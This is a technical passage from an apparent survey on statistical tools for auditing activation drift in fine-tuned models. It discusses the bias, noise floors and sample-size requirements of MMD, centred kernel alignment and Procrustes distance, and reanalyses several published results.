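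| Three variants of VQAv2 | 20.06–20.28 | 0.06–0.28 |
| TextVQA | 21.92–22.47 | 1.92–2.47 |
| VizWiz | 23.02–23.75 | 3.02–3.75 |

Huang and colleagues don't say which estimator they used, so this explanation is an inference, but the row for VQAv2 itself is strong evidence for it. The scores look like biased estimates of MMD². An unbiased estimate for two samples from the same dataset would be close to 0, and reporting MMD, the square root of 0.002, would have given a score of about 447.

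The scores' last digits suggest that the kernel was also far too narrow. If k is 1 for identical embeddings and practically 0 for all others, each pair of duplicates within a sample adds 2/n², which is 0.02 on the table's scale, and each match between the two samples subtracts the same amount. All 24 scores for question embeddings and joint embeddings of image and question are multiples of 0.02, which would happen by chance in about one in 17 million tables. On this reading, VizWiz's score of 23.18 for questions means there were 159 more duplicate pairs within the samples than between them. Repeated questions could explain duplicate question embeddings, but duplicate joint embeddings are harder to explain because the image would have to repeat too. Scores for image embeddings don't follow the pattern, so some different images must have been close enough to count as partly similar.

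A kernel this narrow gives 20 whether the two samples come from the same distribution or from completely different ones, provided neither sample contains duplicates. In the Gaussian example with γ = 1, a computer would return exactly 20.00 whether fine-tuning had changed nothing, shifted every activation by 10 or shrunk them all by a tenth.

Huang and colleagues conclude that MMD shows similar trends to the Mahalanobis distance. TextVQA and VizWiz are clearly above the floor, so the table contains some information about those two. The differences among VQAv2 and its three variants would amount to at most 14 duplicate pairs. The raw scores also obscure the real contrast, because nearly all of each score is floor, and 23.18 is therefore only 16 per cent above 20.02.

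### Why the error bound doesn't depend on width

In the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1. The average of n independent vectors of length 1 misses the true average by a squared distance of

(1 − average k(x, x′))/n

in expectation, which is at most 1/n in any number of dimensions. By the triangle inequality, the biased estimate of MMD differs from the population MMD by no more than the errors of the two sample averages added together. That is at most 2/√n on average, or 0.063 for n = 1,000. Gretton and colleagues prove a bound of this order and show that much larger errors are exponentially unlikely. The Wasserstein distance has no such guarantee.

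An error of 0.063 is small next to the largest possible MMD, which is √2, but many changes of interest produce a much smaller MMD than that. For a shift by a vector δ in the Gaussian example,

MMD² = 2 × (1 + 4/γ²)^(−d/2) × (1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/(γ² + 4)))

With γ² = 2d, this is about 0.37‖δ‖²/d. A shift of length 1 gives an MMD of 0.0095, well below the error bound. The bound is loose, and a test at n = 1,000 would usually detect this shift, but the auditor can't conclude that from the bound alone.

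Gretton and colleagues also show that no test, whatever its statistic, is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size, so any guarantee of power has to state which kinds of change it covers. Suppose we draw a million activations from the original model and define a new distribution that returns one of them at random. The new distribution differs from the original because it can produce only a million values. But a sample of 1,000 from it contains no repeats about 61 per cent of the time, and is then indistinguishable from a sample of the original.

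### Fair comparisons across widths

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out to correct the belief that kernel and distance tests work well in high dimensions. They traced it partly to people confusing estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero. Testing can be harder than estimating for MMD, because the true value may be close to zero, so an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a powerful test. People expected that it would because estimation is the harder task for the mean of a Gaussian.

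The belief also came from how researchers had designed their simulations. If old activations are centred on the origin and new ones on (1, 1, …, 1), each added dimension brings more evidence of a difference, so the test may seem unaffected by dimension only because the difference keeps getting easier to detect. Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows, since that divergence limits how well any test can do. Centring the new activations on (1, 0, …, 0) instead meets this condition, and they called such alternatives fair.

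Power against fair alternatives fell as the dimension grew, at every bandwidth tested from γ = 1 to γ = d. It also fell with dimension when the means were equal and the only difference was the variance of one coordinate, raised from 1 to 4. The biased and unbiased estimates had practically the same power, as expected, because subtracting a known bias doesn't reduce the spread of the estimates.

Reddi and colleagues explain the loss by the shrinking population value. At a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence, MMD² falls like 1/d with a well-chosen bandwidth and exponentially with one that is too narrow. This explanation is incomplete, because the noise in the estimate shrinks too. What matters is the ratio of the two, which the same group worked out a year later. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, show that for a small shift δ, with variance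 1 in every direction and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the power is approximately

Φ(−1.645 + n‖δ‖²/√(8d))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The dimension enters through √d. With n = 1,000 and a shift of length 0.5, the test would detect the change almost always at a width of 100 and about 40 per cent of the time at a width of 4096.

The same formula holds for the Gaussian MMD, the energy distance and a test that only compares the two sample averages. Ramdas and colleagues call this a free lunch because the kernel tests can in principle detect any difference, yet they detect shifts in the mean as well as a specialised test does. They also prove that no test does better in the worst case when the variance is equal in all directions. The proof requires γ² to be much larger than the typical squared distance, but in their experiments the result also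 held when the two were about equal.

A fair alternative may or may not resemble fine-tuning. It represents a change that stays the same size while the number of irrelevant directions grows, such as a new feature along one direction. If fine-tuning instead moved every coordinate by the same small amount a, then ‖δ‖² would be da², the ratio in the formula would grow like √d, and a wider model would be easier to audit.

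Unequal variances can make a shift harder to detect than a large width does. For a general covariance Σ, √(8d) becomes √(8 tr(Σ²)). In the Gaussian example, a shift of length 10 is about 550 standard deviations of noise. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1000, as in the earlier example of an enormous coordinate, the same shift is only 0.035 standard deviations of noise for a comparison of averages. MMD with a wide bandwidth behaves almost the same way, so such coordinates need the same treatment as for the sliced distance.

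### Which changes MMD can see

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extended the analysis from shifts to other changes. In its analysis, the dimension d and the combined size N of the two samples grow together, and γ² grows in proportion to d.

The argument starts from the fact that all distances become similar in high dimensions. In the Gaussian example, the standard deviation of the squared distances is only about 2 per cent of their average. Over such a narrow range, the curve exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²) is almost a straight line. If it were exactly straight, MMD² would be a multiple of the squared distance between the two averages, and MMD would detect no other change. Its sensitivity to other changes comes from the kernel's curvature. To leading order, the curvature makes MMD sensitive to the total variance of each cloud, because a change in total variance shifts all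 the distances at once. The next term depends on the individual covariances, and later terms on higher moments such as skewness, with sharply decreasing weight.

Which terms rise above the noise depends on how fast the sample grows compared with the dimension:

| Growth of total sample size N | What MMD mainly detects | The limit at d = 4096 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than d^(1/2) | Averages and total variance | 64 |
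| Slower than d^(3/2) | Averages and covariances | about 262,000 |
| Slower than d^(7/2) | The first four moments | about 4 trillion |

The limits in the last column are the formulas evaluated at 4096. The theorems describe rates of growth, so these limits are orders of magnitude rather than exact thresholds. Most audits use between 64 and 262,000 activations. In that range, MMD can detect a large enough change in covariance, but it is expected to miss most changes that leave both averages and covariances unchanged.

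Yan and Zhang give an explicit formula for the signal when only the correlations change and the averages and total variance stay fixed. Let F be the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. With a Gaussian kernel and γ² = 2d, the signal is the same as for a shift in the mean whose squared length is F/(2d). At a width of d = 4096, F is divided by 8192, so a change in correlations produces very little signal.

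The table applies these results to the Gaussian example. The calculation does not come from a published audit. It assumes γ² = 8,192 and 1,000 separate inputs per model. Under these assumptions, the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.000016 when nothing has changed.

| What fine-tuning does | Squared W₂ | Population MMD² | MMD² in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
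| Shifts all activations by one vector of length 10 | 100 | 0.0089 | about 550 |
| Shrinks all activations by 10% | 41 | 0.0037 | about 225 |
| Raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5 in each of 2,048 pairs of coordinates | 279 | 0.000011 | 0.7 |
| Doubles the standard deviation along one direction | 1 | 0.00000015 | 0.009 |

The third change affects every coordinate and has the largest Wasserstein distance in the table, but an MMD test would detect it only about one time in six. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a model's activations stayed the same. It mainly bounds how much their average and overall spread could have changed.

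Yan and Zhang checked their power formula in simulations with 800 dimensions, comparing independent coordinates with coordinates whose correlation was 0.7 between neighbours and fell with distance. The formula gives a power of about 9 per cent with 28 samples per group and nearly 100 per cent with 573, and the simulated power matched it closely. A moderate sample can therefore detect a broad change in correlation at moderate width. They also compared a Gaussian with a Poisson distribution of the same mean and variance in 50 dimensions. When N was small compared with d^(3/2), the test rejected hardly more often than its false-alarm rate.

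The theorems assume that each activation is a linear mixture of independent variables and that no direction's variance grows with the width. Language models can violate the second condition badly. If a few directions carry most of the variance, distances between activations vary widely, so the kernel is no longer close to a straight line and MMD may detect more complicated changes in those directions. It would still barely detect changes in the thousands of directions with little variance.

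### Choosing the bandwidth

The usual rule, the median heuristic, sets the bandwidth γ to the median distance between all pairs of activations in the combined sample. A typical pair then has a similarity of about 0.37, which prevents the failure that probably affected the *FRAMES-VQA* table. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for shifts, a wider bandwidth changes hardly anything.

The rule works less well for other changes. Yan and Zhang find that for a change in correlations, power rises as the bandwidth shrinks. In the table's third row, halving γ² would double the signal relative to the noise and raise the power from about 17 to about 40 per cent. In their comparison at γ² = d, the Gaussian kernel also gave a signal four times as strong as that of the energy distance, and the energy distance has no bandwidth to adjust. These results hold only while γ² stays in proportion to d. When γ² is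 far smaller than d, no two activations count as similar and the signal disappears.

*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) uses real embeddings of music and images. Across fifteen pairs of music collections, MMD² at the median bandwidth was 0.64 to 0.67 times the squared shift in the average divided by the squared bandwidth, so it contained hardly any other information. The paper then applied a rotation and a shift of matched Wasserstein size to embeddings from three audio and music models. For each model, the test detected the shift in all 20 draws, but it detected the rotation in only 1, 4 and 0 of the 20, respectively.

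MMDAgg is a test that combines many kernels and bandwidths and adjusts its threshold to account for trying them all. On each of two sets of image embeddings, it detected the rotation in 20 of 20 draws, while a test using the median bandwidth detected it in 3 and 2 draws, respectively. When restricted to Gaussian kernels, MMDAgg detected it in only 5 and 7, so much of the gain came from using other kernels. The activations evidently contained enough information to reveal the rotation, but the default settings usually missed it.

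Other papers choose the bandwidth in different ways. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) sums Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths to depend less on any one of them. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which looks for hallucinations by comparing features of a language model's outputs, uses the 25th percentile of distances in a separate calibration set. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) found the median a reliable default for fitting statistical models, and suggests choosing the bandwidth on held-out data as an improvement. The task did not involve detecting small differences, so the result is only weak evidence about power in an audit.

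An auditor can also learn the kernel. A common approach is to tune the bandwidth, or train a neural network that transforms the activations before the kernel compares them, to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation. This can reveal a change that no standard kernel would. As with a search for the best projection, the auditor has to learn the kernel on one set of inputs and compute the reported MMD on another. The median heuristic doesn't need this precaution in a permutation test, because the median distance between points in the combined sample stays the same when the auditor shuffles the labels "old" and "new".

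Choosing the kernel on held-out data keeps the test valid, but MMD values from different kernels still aren't comparable because each kernel defines its own distance. In the Gaussian example, a shift of length 10 has an MMD² of 0.0089 at γ² = 2d, 0.0065 at γ² = d and about a billionth at γ² = d/10. To compare the size of the changes in two fine-tunes or two layers, an auditor has to fix one kernel in advance. Even then, comparing layers is difficult because the same γ is smaller relative to the activations in a layer with larger activations.

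### MMD between a model's layers before and after surgery

In *Hopscotch*, Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025) speed up a model by skipping some of its attention blocks, which move information between tokens. They then train a few scaling factors that strengthen or weaken the outputs of the remaining parts. To see whether the scaling restored the activations (hidden states) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured the MMD between the activations of the original model and those of the shortened one, with and without scaling, at seven layers.

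| Layer | MMD without scaling | MMD with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 19 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 21 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 23 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 26 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The values are lower with scaling at all seven layers, which supports the claim that scaling brings the activations closer to the original. If Eyceoz and colleagues used the same inputs and kernel for both columns, a floor common to both would not change which column is lower.

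The sizes are much harder to interpret, because the paper gives no sample size, kernel, bandwidth, estimator or error bar. If the values are biased estimates of MMD, not squared, from independent samples with a narrow Gaussian kernel, then the floor, the value expected when nothing changes, is √(2/n) for n activations per model. With 1,000 activations it would be 0.045, or about 40 per cent of the smallest value in the table, and with about 165 it would equal that value. If the values are squared, the floor with 1,000 activations is only 0.002 and hardly matters. If both models ran on the same prompts, as seems likely, the biased estimate is zero when nothing changes.

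Eyceoz and colleagues highlight a fall of more than 57 per cent at layer 19, from 0.2598 to 0.1098. That percentage depends on whether the values are MMD or MMD², which the paper does not report. The fall is 82 per cent in MMD² if the values are MMD, and 35 per cent in MMD if they are MMD². Comparisons between layers are even less reliable, because activations usually grow in later layers. If the bandwidth was the same at every layer, the rise from 0.26 at layer 19 to 0.62 at layer 28 could partly reflect larger activations.

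## Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar. Unlike the distances in the earlier sections, it needs paired activations, meaning activations from both models on the same inputs. Auditors usually report the drift, 1 − CKA. With few inputs, the usual estimate of CKA is too close to 1, so the drift comes out too small and a large change can look like no change.

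### Two tables of similarities

To compute CKA, the auditor runs both models on the same n inputs and subtracts each model's average activation. For each model, the auditor then fills an n × n table with the inner products between the centred activations of every pair of inputs. If K is the table for the old model and L the table for the new one,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

If we write each table as one long list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

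This is the linear version. Other versions replace the inner product with a kernel such as the Gaussian. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) that nearly everyone uses the linear version, which statisticians had long known as the RV coefficient.

When each activation has one coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation between the old and new values. The three inputs used earlier to illustrate matching have old activations 0, 4 and 10 and new activations 5, 1 and 12, which give a CKA of 0.51.

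### What the score ignores

Rotating all activations leaves their inner products unchanged. Multiplying all activations by the same number scales their inner products by a common factor, which the division removes. Subtracting the averages removes any shift common to all inputs. The table below applies centred kernel alignment to the Gaussian example from earlier sections (d = 4096, variance 1 in every direction), with values we calculated for unlimited data.

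| What fine-tuning does | Squared W₂ | Drift (1 − CKA) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts all activations by one vector of length 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Shrinks all activations by 10% | 41 | 0 |
| Rotates all activations by 20 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles the standard deviation along one direction | 1 | 0.001 |
| Mixes noise into every coordinate, leaving a correlation of 0.95 with its old value and the same variance | 0 | 0.10 |

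CKA can't detect a shift that is the same for all inputs, at any sample size. Such a shift could matter a great deal in a fine-tuned model, because its later layers may still be adapted to activations in their original position.

CKA also weights each direction by the square of its variance. In the earlier example, 50 directions have a standard deviation of 30 and the other 4,046 have a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning replaced the activations in all 4,046 with fresh noise, the true drift would be 0.0001.

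Other changes lower CKA without affecting what the network does. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, multiplied each neuron's output in three image classifiers by its own random factor between 0 and 2, then adjusted the rest of each network so that it still computed the same function. Across 50 such rescalings and 25,000 ImageNet photographs, CKA between the old and new activations in the last hidden layer averaged 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the network. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a rescaling, but a drift of 0.10 doesn't by itself show that a model's behaviour changed.

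### The noise floor

The usual estimate is well above 0 for unrelated activations because it includes the diagonal of each table. Each diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself, which is large and positive in any model.

Suppose that each model's activations have d independent coordinates with variance 1, and that the two models' activations are independent of each other. Then each of the n diagonal entries is about d in both tables. The roughly n² other entries average zero and have a variance of d.

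- In the numerator, the diagonal contributes nd². The other products are positive as often as negative and nearly cancel.
- In the denominator, each sum of squares is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the other entries.

The ratio is nd²/(nd² + n²d), so

average CKA of unrelated activations ≈ d/(n + d)

For n = 300 and d = 4096, this is 0.93. If the two widths differ, the formula becomes 1/√((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)). Murphy and colleagues trace an almost identical formula to Age Smilde and co-authors' 2008 work on the RV coefficient.

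Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. For them, the same argument gives a floor of D/(n + D), where D is the effective dimension and n is the number of inputs. This assumes that both models have about the same D and that activations don't differ too much in length. With D = 50 and 300 inputs, the floor is only 0.14.

An auditor can compute the floor without knowing D, because the average CKA over all reorderings of one model's inputs is exactly the geometric mean of the two plug-in effective dimensions, divided by n − 1. In the example with three inputs, both effective dimensions are 1, so the average is 0.5, and the score of 0.51 is about what chance would produce.

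This floor has affected published conclusions. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with up to eight times as many coordinates as inputs. Raw CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, which looked like evidence that better models converge on similar representations. Calibrating against shuffled inputs, which also corrected for reporting only the best-matching layers, reduced the correlation to 0.45.

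### Small samples hide change

Scores in an audit of a fine-tuned model are usually near 1, far above the floor, but the diagonal still distorts them. Let C be the population CKA. The diagonal entries contribute nd² as before. The products of the other entries no longer cancel and add up to C × n²d. The estimate is therefore

(nd² + C × n²d) / (nd² + n²d) = (d + nC)/(d + n)

Subtracting this from 1 gives

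measured drift ≈ true drift × n/(n + d)

With 300 inputs and d = 4096, the factor is 0.068, so a true drift of 0.30 is measured as 0.02. An auditor would report a CKA of 0.98 and probably conclude that fine-tuning barely changed the layer. To produce a true drift of 0.30 in this example, fine-tuning would have to replace about 16 per cent of each coordinate's variance with variation unrelated to its old value.

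Gröger and colleagues prove the limiting case for a model in which the two activations for each input share a common signal. The population CKA stays fixed below 1, but the estimate goes to 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

For activations with unequal variances, D again replaces d. The next table gives the measured drift when the true drift is 0.30. We derived the factor and calculated the table ourselves, assuming Gaussian activations with the same effective dimension in both models.

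| Inputs | D = 4096 | D = 500 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The auditor needs about nine times as many inputs as the effective dimension, D, to bring the measured drift within 10 per cent of the true drift, which is 450 inputs for D = 50 and about 37,000 for D = 4096. Oskin found effective dimensions of ten to seventy in small transformers, which would make the bias fairly mild at 300 inputs. But when the effective dimension is low, a few directions determine nearly the whole score. In the example with 50 strong directions, D is 59, so 300 inputs would estimate CKA quite well, but the score would barely change if everything in the other 4,046 directions were lost.

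Drift comparisons are misleading when the sets of activations compared differ in effective dimension. Suppose the true drift is 0.30 on both harmful and harmless prompts, with 300 prompts of each kind. If the activations have an effective dimension of 50 on harmful prompts and 500 on harmless ones, the measured drifts are 0.26 and 0.11. An auditor who takes their ratio would report that activations moved more than twice as much on harmful prompts. The same problem can arise when comparing two layers of the same model.

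The plug-in effective dimension offers a quick check for whether the measured drift is far too low. Under the same assumptions, the factor n/(n + D) is about 1 minus the ratio of the plug-in effective dimension to n. With 300 inputs, the measured drift is only about 7 per cent of the true drift if the plug-in value is 280, and about 86 per cent if it is 43.

Averaging CKA over small batches doesn't reduce its bias. An auditor might use batches of 64 inputs because the full tables take too much memory, but each batch then has the bias of a sample of 64. Even after a million inputs, the average is still 0.005 when the true drift is 0.30.

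### Leaving out the diagonal

The remedy resembles the one for the MMD, where the unbiased estimate leaves out each activation's similarity to itself. Le Song and co-authors derived an unbiased estimate of the numerator of CKA, which is known as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It starts from the tables of inner products before centring, with every diagonal entry set to zero. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of row i in the two tables, and let R and S be the totals. The estimate is

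H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − (2/(n − 2)) Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ + RS/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms replace the subtraction of averages, which would otherwise bring each input's similarity to itself back into the calculation. Debiased CKA uses this estimate three times:

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and negative values are normal when two sets of activations are unrelated. It is still exactly 1 when the two models are identical.

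Murphy and colleagues tested both versions by comparing a random table of 1,024 samples and 1,024 coordinates with unrelated random tables of 1,024 samples and between 10 and 250,000 coordinates. The usual score rose steeply with the number of coordinates. The formula for two different widths gives 0.07 at 10 coordinates, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed at about zero.

They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people looking at the same 720 pictures. Pairing each picture with the response to a different one should have removed any similarity, but the usual score fell only slightly, while debiased CKA fell to zero. Only the debiased scores recovered the known resemblance between early visual areas and a network's early layers. For recordings of the brain's magnetic field, debiased CKA was zero even with the correct pairing, while the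 usual score indicated some similarity.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) added random noise to activations averaged over a language model's tokens, and separately shuffled the pairing of inputs. Both increased the usual CKA, though neither can create real similarity, so the paper reports debiased CKA. The formula for the floor suggests that noise in every direction increases the score by raising the effective dimension, and with it the floor.

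Armenta also used the debiased version and checked it by shuffling. The rescaling experiment used 25,000 images, but the check used only 2,048, on three networks with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The resulting values were 0.00002, 0.0003 and 0.0005. At that sample size, chance alone would typically produce values within about 0.0007 of zero, so the check found no sign of bias. However, the check gave only one value per network, and it tested the estimator where the true CKA is 0, whereas CKA is near 1 in audits of fine-tuned models.

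Our calculation for the Gaussian example suggests that the estimator also works well near 1. With 300 inputs, d = 4096 and a true drift of 0.30 spread evenly over all coordinates, debiased CKA averages very close to 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.0025. With 64 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.011. The estimate is precise because 300 inputs form almost 45,000 pairs, and in this many dimensions each pair provides nearly independent evidence. It will be less precise for real activations, particularly if a few inputs have enormous activations that dominate the sums. Even so, an auditor with a few hundred inputs would gain much more from switching to the debiased estimator than from collecting a few hundred more inputs.

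The debiased version removes only the similarity of an input to itself, so if the auditor counts several tokens from the same text as separate inputs, their similarities to one another can cause some of the same inflation. It also divides H values, and although H is unbiased, a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*) show that averaging each of the three H values over many batches before dividing reduces this bias. An auditor with limited memory can do the same, and the result improves with every batch.

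### When the coordinates are a sample too

Chun and colleagues object that Murphy and colleagues drew too broad a conclusion from the random tables. Debiased CKA gave zero for any number of coordinates, and Murphy and colleagues took this to mean that it no longer depends on that number. Chun and colleagues show that this holds only when the true CKA is zero. If the recorded neurons are themselves a sample from a larger population, as they are in any brain recording, the debiased estimate is too low by a factor of about

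1/√((1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two full populations. The formula assumes that every neuron has the same variance.

The error comes from the denominator. H(K, K) compares a population with itself, so each recorded neuron is matched with itself, which inflates the result. The numerator has no such term because it compares two different sets of neurons. In one simulation, two populations responded to the same 300 independent features of the input, and their true CKA was 1. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula gives 0.40, and the simulations confirmed the formula.

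The same problem appeared in real recordings. Chun and colleagues split the electrodes in one area of a monkey's visual cortex into two groups. Both groups sample the same population, so their CKA should be 1, but the usual and debiased estimates were both well below that and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. A new estimator that also leaves out each neuron's match with itself came close to 1. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, also find that recording too few neurons makes CKA too low. They attribute this to the principal directions of the recorded activity, which don't line up with those of the whole population when few neurons are recorded.

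An auditor of a language model can read all 4096 numbers in a layer, so there are no unrecorded neurons. The population value is defined over those 4096 coordinates, and only the inputs are sampled. Chun and colleagues themselves mention a network layer as a case where all features can be observed, and Kang and colleagues contrast artificial networks, which researchers can analyse in full, with brains. The objection about unrecorded neurons is correct for neuroscience but doesn't apply to debiased CKA in a full-width audit.

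The problem returns if the auditor discards coordinates to save memory. Suppose a layer has an effective dimension of 70 and the auditor projects each model's activations onto 256 random directions, drawn separately for the two models. The formula gives a CKA of 0.79 for two identical models, a false drift of 0.21. Using the same 256 directions for both models restores the score for identical models to exactly 1, but keeping the full width is safer. The tables K and L are n × n whatever the width, so once they exist, full activations add little to the memory the calculation needs.

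### Convergence on ImageNet

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured how many images CKA needs. The study compared 64 vision models on subsets of ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, using 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images per class. It recorded how much CKA changed for each pair of models from one subset size to the next. Most versions of CKA, including the linear one, stabilised at ten images per class, or 10,000 in total. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel needed 30,000. The study then drew 500 random subsets of these sizes for six of the models. Linear CKA was stable across them, while CKA with the narrow kernel varied slightly more, even with three times as many images.

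With the usual estimator, a score that stops changing as inputs are added may still be some way from its population value. If the effective dimension is 1,000 and the true CKA is 0.50, the estimator would average 0.545 at 10,000 inputs and 0.524 at 20,000. That difference of 0.02 is easy to miss in a plot of many model pairs. By the formula for drift, 10,000 inputs keep the loss in measured drift below 10 per cent only if the effective dimension is below about 1,100.

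The figure of 10,000 is also specific to the study's setting. The study compared separately trained models on varied photographs, while an audit compares a model with its own fine-tune, often on one kind of prompt. For linear CKA on such prompts, the debiased estimator may well need far fewer than 10,000 inputs, and the usual estimator may need more if the effective dimension is high.

Because CKA scores crowd near 1, the study also takes their arccosine, which turns each score back into an angle. This makes high scores easier to tell apart but does not remove the sampling bias. In the example with 300 inputs, the estimate of 0.98 becomes an angle of 0.20 radians, while the true value of 0.70 becomes 0.80 radians.

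Narrow kernels need more data because only close neighbours count as similar, and a small sample contains few of them. In the extreme case, every input is similar only to itself. Both tables then have ones on the diagonal and practically zeros elsewhere, so the usual CKA is about 1 for any two models. Leaving out the diagonal removes this false agreement but leaves almost nothing to compare. An auditor checking whether fine-tuning changed the fine detail of a layer therefore has to use a wider kernel or many more inputs.

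## Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap

CKA with a narrow kernel compares only close neighbours. Neighbour overlap does this more simply, by counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours stay the same after fine-tuning. The Procrustes distance compares whole activations after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible. Like CKA, both measures need paired activations. With a few thousand inputs, the Procrustes distance can be far too small. Neighbour overlap has a low, known chance level, but its value depends on how many inputs the auditor uses.

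### What remains after the best rotation

If x and y are the old and new activations of one input, centred as for CKA, the squared Procrustes distance is

ρ² = least average of ‖x − Qy‖²

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. There is no need to search for Q, because the minimum has a formula:

ρ² = tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2‖Σ₁₂‖*

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the old and new activations. Σ₁₂ is their cross-covariance, which measures how each old coordinate varies with each new one. The nuclear norm ‖Σ₁₂‖* is the sum of the singular values of Σ₁₂, and it equals the largest average of x·Qy over all rotations Q.

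The earlier example with three inputs (0, 4 and 10 become 5, 1 and 12) has only one coordinate, so Q can only keep its sign or flip it. Keeping the sign gives the smaller distance, with ρ² = 10.9. This is the mean squared displacement, 12.7, minus the squared difference between the two averages, 1.8.

The formula resembles the one for transport between two Gaussians, and Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) prove in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the two are closely linked. The Gaussian distance compares two d × d covariances and ignores which activation belongs to which input. The same formula applied to K/n and L/n, where K and L are the n × n tables of inner products that CKA uses, gives exactly the Procrustes distance.

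CKA and Procrustes therefore start from the same tables, but Harvey and colleagues find that their similarity scores can differ two- or threefold. The Procrustes score is

cos θ = ‖Σ₁₂‖* / √(tr Σ₁ × tr Σ₂)

which is 1 for identical models and 0 for unrelated ones. It weights each direction by its variance, while CKA uses the square of the variance. In the earlier example with 50 strong directions and 4,046 weak ones, replacing everything in the weak directions with fresh noise lowered CKA by 0.0001. It lowers cos θ by 0.08. With unlimited data, Procrustes would be the much better choice for finding changes in weak directions.

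### The rotation fits the sample

The squared Procrustes distance estimated from a sample is too small on average, because the rotation is fitted to that same sample. The rotation that is best for the whole distribution would give the right squared distance on average, but the one that is best for the sample can only give an equal or smaller value.

The exact Wasserstein distance is also a minimum, but in an independent design its estimate is too large. The best transport plan for the whole distributions matches each old activation to a partner that the new sample almost certainly doesn't contain, so the auditor has to match it to activations farther away. Rotations don't have this problem, because every rotation is available at any sample size.

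The table shows the size of the error in the Gaussian example (d = 4096, variance 1 in every direction). The values come from random-matrix theory, not from a published audit. In the middle column, the new activations are independent of the old ones. In the last column, each coordinate has the same variance as before and a correlation of 0.95 with its old value.

| Inputs | Estimated ρ², unrelated activations (true value 8,192) | Estimated ρ², correlation 0.95 (true value 410) |
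|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 49 |
| 4,096 | 2,050 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 3,930 | about 320 |
| 100,000 | 6,790 | about 400 |

With 1,000 inputs, a layer completely scrambled by fine-tuning would score 500, close to the true value for a layer that had barely changed. Independent activations at this width are almost equal in length and almost perpendicular, so any two sets of 1,000 have nearly the same shape, and some rotation nearly aligns them.

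For a small change spread over all coordinates, the estimate is about n/(2d) times the true value when n is below d, and about 1 − d/(2n) times the true value when n is above d. Getting within 10 per cent of the true value takes about five inputs per coordinate, or about 20,000 inputs at this width.

### How bad the error can get

Pospisil and colleagues prove limits on this error for any activations no longer than B√d, where B is a constant. They divide the error in ρ² by d, since ρ² itself tends to grow with the width. Their upper bound on the error per dimension is then roughly

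2B² × d × √(ln 2d) / √n

With B = 1, ρ²/d can't exceed 2. At d = 4096, the bound falls below 2 only after about 150 million inputs, so it is uninformative for a real audit, which would use fewer.

They also construct a bad case. Every coordinate in both networks is +1 or −1 at random, and the networks are independent, so the true cross-covariance is zero. Each entry of the estimated cross-covariance is an average of n random signs, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The d singular values of such a matrix lie between 0 and 2√(d/n) and average 0.85√(d/n). The estimate adds them all up as if they were real similarity. For n much larger than d, the error per dimension is therefore

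(16/3π) × B² × √(d/n) ≈ 1.7 × B² × √(d/n)

For d = 4096, bringing this error down to a tenth of the true distance would take about 295,000 inputs.

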